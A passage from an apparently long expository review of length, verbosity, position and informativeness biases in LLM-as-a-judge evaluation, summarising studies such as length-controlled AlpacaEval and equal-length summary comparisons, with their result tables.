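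The 2023 study tested this kind of padding on 23 answers that contained a numbered list. The researchers had GPT-4 rephrase each list without adding anything new, then put the rephrased copy in front of the original. All the judges were prone to rating the padded answer as better, though GPT-4 was much less so than the others. The same judges always declared a tie between two identical answers, so testing them only on identical answers would have missed the problem.

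Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, ran both tests on five judges. The padding test had 50 pairs, with answers averaging 64 words in the shorter versions and 178 in the longer ones. The cutting test had 25 pairs, with complete answers of about 485 words and versions that stopped after about 182. For padding, Soumik computed

padding preference = share of pairs where the judge chose the longer answer − share where it chose the shorter

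A judge that always chose the longer answer would score 1, and one with no preference would score 0. All five judges chose the complete answer in 88% to 100% of the pairs in the cutting test, but they differed in the padding test. The table also shows how often each judge agreed with human verdicts on 400 pairs from MT-Bench, a set of chat questions. The combined prompt told the judge to reason step by step and score the answers on five criteria. Soumik ran it with the answers in both orders and recorded a tie if the two verdicts differed.

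| Judge | Padding preference, plain prompt | Padding preference, combined prompt | Agreement with people, plain (%) | Agreement with people, combined (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.56 | 65.0 | 69.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.32 | 66.0 | 65.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.36 | 63.5 | 71.0 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.28 | 65.0 | 65.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.14 | 58.0 | 69.5 |

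With the plain prompt, three judges favoured the longer answer, GPT-4o was neutral and Claude slightly favoured the shorter one. Claude's −0.12 amounts to six pairs out of 50, which could easily be chance. In 16 of the 50 pairs, the "expanded" answer was shorter than the original, and Soumik scored whichever was actually longer, so those pairs don't really test padding.

The prompt mattered as much as the choice of judge. With the combined prompt, all five judges favoured longer answers, possibly because completeness and depth of reasoning were among the five criteria. The same prompt brought Claude's verdicts much closer to people's. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only judge whose preference for padding fell, and also the only one whose agreement with people fell, by half a point. Five judges are too few to establish a pattern, but getting a judge to agree with people and getting it to ignore padding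 may be different goals.

The high scores on the cutting test are weak evidence that language models notice omissions in summaries. A summary that leaves out a settlement still reads as a finished text, unlike an answer that stops partway.

### From longer answers winning to biased judges

Evaluators often infer bias simply from the fact that longer answers win. The inference runs:

1. Judges choose the longer of two answers much more than half the time.
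2. The longer answers are no better, on average, than the shorter ones.
3. A judge that responded only to quality would therefore choose the longer answer about half the time.
4. So the judges respond to length itself.

The first step is true in many tests, but not all. The third follows from the second. Most of the dispute is about the second, because a longer answer often contains more information.

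Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) make this objection in detail in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*. They treat the quality a judge perceives as the sum of desirability and information mass. Desirability covers qualities such as correctness and consistency and doesn't depend on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, which grows with length. They measure it by conditional entropy, roughly how unpredictable the answer's words are given the question.

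In one study, GPT-4 answered the same questions under different instructions, then judged these answers against its ordinary ones. Answers repeated three times, which made them longer without adding information, won less than half the time. Lengthy answers full of broad, unrelated detail also lost clearly. Detailed answers beat ordinary ones, which beat concise ones. A prompt that asked for relevant, logical and richly detailed answers raised GPT-4's win rate on one set of questions from 50% to 70%.

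These results show that the judge did not simply count words, but length may still have influenced it. Three identical copies are an obvious defect, and subtler padding, such as the rephrased lists of 2023, did mislead judges. Conditional entropy is also a doubtful measure of useful information, because an irrelevant but surprising sentence also has high entropy.

Human preferences give the objection more support. *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2023) compared automatic methods with the judgments of hired experts in seven fields, including biology, law and history, who chose between paragraph-length answers. Always picking the longer answer matched the experts' choice in 68% of 129 pairs, compared with 58% for ROUGE and 57% for BERTScore. Only a version of GPT-3 trained on human preferences did better, at 69%. Two experts agreed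 with each other about 80% of the time.

The experts' written reasons help explain this. In 50 explanations, they named completeness as decisive 12 times, twice as often as the crowdworkers in an earlier study, who cared more about conciseness. So length was a fair stand-in for something the experts wanted, but not a reliable one. On four larger sets of human preferences, picking the longer answer matched people's choices only 48% to 61% of the time, and only 38% of the time when people judged coherence in one of those sets.

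A judge's bias towards length is better measured by how much more often it chooses the longer answer than experts do. If experts choose the longer answer in 68% of pairs and a judge does so in 74%, the bias is 6 percentage points, not the 24 points by which the judge exceeds an even split. Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023) made this kind of comparison in *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* and found that GPT-4 preferred longer answers more than people did. The extra information in longer answers can't explain this difference, as long as people's preferences are a fair standard. That is uncertain for summaries, since people who haven't read the source also tend to favour longer ones.

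#### When the extra detail is false

A preference for complete answers can also mislead a judge. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (Zou, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) examines judges that compare two answers to a question about an image. In one example, the question was about the name of a park. One answer correctly said that the image didn't show the name, and the other gave an invented name. The judge chose the invented name, although the same model answered correctly when asked directly.

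GPT-4o agreed with human annotators 85% of the time when they preferred the more informative answer, but only 26% of the time when they preferred the less informative one. Zou and colleagues call this difference in accuracy, 59 points for GPT-4o, informativeness bias. This bias shrank in four models on two benchmarks when the two answers were nearly equal in length, but it was still 26 to 45.5 points. Much of what looks like a preference for longer answers is thus a preference for more informative ones. GPT-4o, one of the models tested, also decided which answer was more informative, so the measure depends partly on its judgment.

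This seems to conflict with the findings of Hu and colleagues, whose judge rejected illogical and inconsistent answers. The results probably differ because a judge can see a contradiction in the answer itself but has to check an invented park name against the image. Similarly, an invented hearing in a legal summary looks like a useful detail until someone checks the file.

### Removing length from the win rate

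AlpacaEval is a test in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with the answers of a fixed baseline, also GPT-4 Turbo. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, asked what the win rate would be if the model's answers were as long as the baseline's. They fitted a regression to the judge's verdicts:

log-odds of a win = model term + φ × tanh(length difference ÷ standard deviation) + instruction term

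The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of winning to the chance of losing. The model term represents how good the model is in general, and the instruction term represents how hard the instruction is. The length difference is the length of the model's answer minus the length of the baseline's. Because tanh levels off at 1, a very long answer gains little over a long one. The coefficient φ measures how strongly length sways the verdict for that model.

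The length-controlled win rate is calculated by setting the length term to zero and averaging the resulting chances of winning over the instructions. Suppose a model's answer to one instruction is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's and has a 60% chance of winning, or log-odds of 0.41. If φ is 0.5, length contributes 0.5 × tanh(1) = 0.38 to the log-odds. Removing that contribution lowers the chance of winning to about 51%.

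To see whether the correction worked, Dubois and colleagues asked models to be as concise or as detailed as possible and compared the win rates, in percent:

| Model and score | Concise | Ordinary | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, plain win rate | 22.9 | 50.0 | 64.3 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, length-controlled | 41.9 | 50.0 | 51.6 |
| Claude 2.1, plain win rate | 9.2 | 15.7 | 24.4 |
| Claude 2.1, length-controlled | 18.2 | 25.3 | 30.3 |
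| Mixtral 8x7B, plain win rate | 13.7 | 18.3 | 24.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B, length-controlled | 23.0 | 23.7 | 23.2 |

Before the correction, a single line in the prompt could move GPT-4 Turbo's win rate by 41 points, compared with about 10 afterwards. The corrected ranking of 38 models also agreed better with Chatbot Arena, a site where people chat with two anonymous models and pick the better one. The rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although the difference could still be due to chance (p = 0.07). Models with shorter answers gained most. Claude 3 Opus, whose answers were about two thirds as long as the baseline's, saw its win rate rise from 29.0% to 40.4%. These results suggest that length influenced Chatbot Arena users less than it influenced the judge.

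#### What the correction may remove

The regression controls for length but not for content. If a model's longer answers win because they include more of what was asked for, the regression attributes those wins to length and removes them. If a model answers some instructions completely and others only partly, φ will be large because its short answers are incomplete, and the correction will raise its score.

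Dubois and colleagues saw that a developer could cause this problem deliberately by shortening a model's bad answers, so that the poor results would appear to come from their length. To prevent this, they added a penalty on φ that is weak enough not to change the scores of models that haven't been manipulated. When a model writes too little about a long source, the effect is the same without anyone intending it, so the penalty may not be enough.

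Hu and colleagues compared length-controlled win rates with human preferences. When GPT-4 answered concisely, people preferred its answers in 10.8% of comparisons, but the length-controlled win rate was 35.2%. When it used the prompt for richer answers, people preferred them in 66.7% of comparisons, and the length-controlled rate was 49.4%. The uncorrected win rate was closer to the human one in both cases. On this evidence, the correction removed a difference in quality that people cared about. The Chatbot Arena result suggests the opposite, but it concerns the ranking of many models, whereas Hu and colleagues compared versions of one model's answers. The two results are compatible because a correction can improve the ranking and still misjudge the value of a longer answer.

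Hu and colleagues instead propose comparing each answer with a baseline answer of similar length. Under this method, training on human preferences still improved a family of open models, but by less than on AlpacaEval, so longer answers accounted for part of the apparent progress.

Developers can still influence the score after it is corrected for length. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) describes a model that follows length instructions closely. Its length-controlled win rate ranged from 23% to 29% depending on the length requested. The researchers take this as evidence that developers can game the score, but it could also mean that some lengths suit the questions better than others.

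Evaluators looking for lost detail should be especially wary of correcting for answer length. A length-controlled comparison between Gemini 2.5 Pro and the legal experts would estimate how the model's summaries of the longest court files would fare if they were as long as the experts' summaries. But the lawyer who reads the model's summaries has only the short versions, so the correction could hide the detail they leave out.

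### Summaries of equal length

An evaluator can make answers equally long before judging them, instead of correcting the scores afterwards. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, with summaries of 200 science articles from the *Guardian*. Four open models summarised each article, and four judges, including GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1, compared the summaries in pairs, with the article included in the prompt.

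With the first drafts, the longer summary won about 74% of the decided pairs, although winners were on average only 13 or 14 words longer than losers. The team then required every summary to be 10% of its article's length, give or take a tenth. The share of first drafts that met this target was 60% for GPT-OSS-120b, half for Qwen3-235B, 20% for Kimi-K2 and 7% for GLM-4.5-Air. Stating the length in the prompt, as An and colleagues did, would therefore not have made these summaries equally long. The team instead used a program to count the words and report the difference to the model, and repeated this until the summary fitted. Only 4 of the 800 summaries never met the target.

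Once the summaries were nearly the same length, the longer one won about 57% of the decided pairs, and winners were on average only about one word longer. A one-word difference is unlikely to have swayed a judge. The models that wrote slightly longer summaries may also have written better ones, which would leave a small link between length and winning even if judges had no bias toward length.

The drop from 74% to 57% shows that something connected with length drove many of the verdicts. Length alone may not be the cause, because shortening a summary also removes facts and lengthening it can add some. Zarei and colleagues collected no human judgments, so nobody knows how many of the original wins were deserved.

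#### The order of the summaries

To check the judges' consistency, the team showed them each pair of equal-length summaries twice, in opposite orders. The order doesn't affect which summary is better, so a judge that changes its verdict must be wrong once. When the judges had to choose one of the two, they changed their verdict on 24% to 53% of the pairs, depending on the judge and the layout of the prompt. When the article came before the summaries, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose whichever summary came first both times in 52% of the pairs, and whichever came second both times in 1%. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured the summary next to the article.

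When judges rated one quality at a time, letting them answer "equal" and having them analyse each summary before comparing the two reduced these disagreements by 44% to 65%. However, the judges then often declined to choose, and they picked the same winner in both orders for only 9% to 29% of the comparisons.

Even with both changes, the judges were least consistent on informativeness, where the typical rate of disagreement between the two orders was 43%, compared with 4% for fluency. Informativeness depends on which important facts each summary includes, so these judges were least reliable on the quality that would reveal lost detail. Comparing summaries of equal length removes most of the effect of length, but it doesn't make the verdict a good measure of omission.

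### A study that found almost no length bias

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on MT-Bench. They measured length bias as the correlation between a judge's verdict and the difference in length between the two answers. The correlation was below 0.011 for every judge, and they conclude that length bias has become much smaller since 2023.

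Better judges can't explain the gap between this result and the others, because several of the studies used the same judges. Norman and colleagues' 21 judges included all five of Soumik's. Llama 3.3 70B had a padding preference of +0.44 in Soumik's study but a correlation of 0.001 in Norman and colleagues'. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-OSS-120b also judged the *Guardian* summaries, where the correlation between length and verdict averaged about 0.25, but Norman and colleagues found correlations of 0.010 and 0.002 for them, respectively.

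The tasks differ in how much there is to judge besides length. MT-Bench includes mathematics and reasoning, where one answer may be right and the other wrong, and a judge that detects the error can decide without considering length. The *Guardian* summaries were much alike, and the padded answers were meant to match their originals in everything but length. Length may therefore serve mainly as a tie-breaker. If so, judges could look unbiased on a test with clear winners and still favour padded answers when two systems are close, which is when a comparison is most useful.

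A correlation also averages over all kinds of questions. If a judge prefers longer answers to writing tasks and shorter ones to factual questions, the two tendencies can cancel out. The padding test avoids this because it changes only one thing within each pair.

But these explanations may not be enough. *InspectorRAGet* (2024) reports that on MT-Bench, answer length correlates strongly with win rate for both model judges and human annotators. The judges tested by Norman and colleagues matched the human verdicts in 79% to 85% of pairs without a human tie, so their verdicts should have shown some of the same correlation. The two findings on length may be compatible, since models that write longer answers can win more often overall even if length is a weak predictor of which answer wins a single pair.

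The correlations are also surprisingly small. With 2,391 pairs, even a judge that ignored length would typically show a correlation of about 0.02 in either direction by chance, but all 21 values lie between 0.0004 and 0.0103. Pooling the verdicts from both orders without reversing the length difference for the swapped pairs would produce numbers like these, because a consistent judge's two verdicts would then cancel. That explanation is speculation, and chance remains possible because all the judges saw the same pairs. Norman and colleagues caution that they used a single judging prompt and one measure of length difference, and they don't claim that the bias has disappeared.

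Formatting complicates all of these comparisons. Soumik found that four of the five judges strongly preferred answers with headings and lists to the same content in plain prose, by +0.40 to +0.76 on the scale used for padding. Two human annotators chose the formatted version only 57% of the time. If longer answers use more headings and lists, some of the judges' apparent preference for length may be a preference for formatting.

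### Summaries that differ from the human one

Word-overlap scores reward a summary for resembling a human reference, while some model judges do nearly the opposite. In *Blind to the Human Touch*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had nine small models (1 to 12 billion parameters) choose between a human summary and a model's summary of the same news story or how-to article. They kept only human summaries of 95 to 105 words, asked for model summaries of about 100 words, and showed each pair in both orders.

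The judges rarely chose the human summary. All but the smallest judge chose the model's summary more often the less it overlapped with the human one. The team measured overlap as the average of two ROUGE and two BLEU scores. When the two summaries were very similar, the verdict depended more on their order. Mistral 7B, for example, chose the model's summary in fewer than 25% of cases once the overlap exceeded 0.5. To get enough summaries with high overlap, the team had models rephrase the human ones, so many of those pairs were near-copies.

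A summary that leaves out what a person considered important shares fewer words with that person's summary, so ROUGE would give it a lower score, while these language-model judges would be more likely to choose it. If an expert's summary mentions a settlement and the model's does not, the two methods could disagree about which system lost detail.

The judges may have been right, since low overlap can also mean that the model chose better content. Some of the texts came from the *CNN* and *Daily Mail* collection, where people had rated the human reference summaries below those written by models. In 2026, people preferred human summaries to those of newer models, but in other collections. Fang and colleagues had no human ratings of their own pairs, so their judges' preference could reflect either a bias against human writing or a fair judgment of weak references.

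Length may not have been fully controlled either. The human summaries were close to 100 words, but the models were only told to write that much, and the *Guardian* study found that first drafts often miss their target length. Small judge models may also behave differently from the large ones developers normally use.
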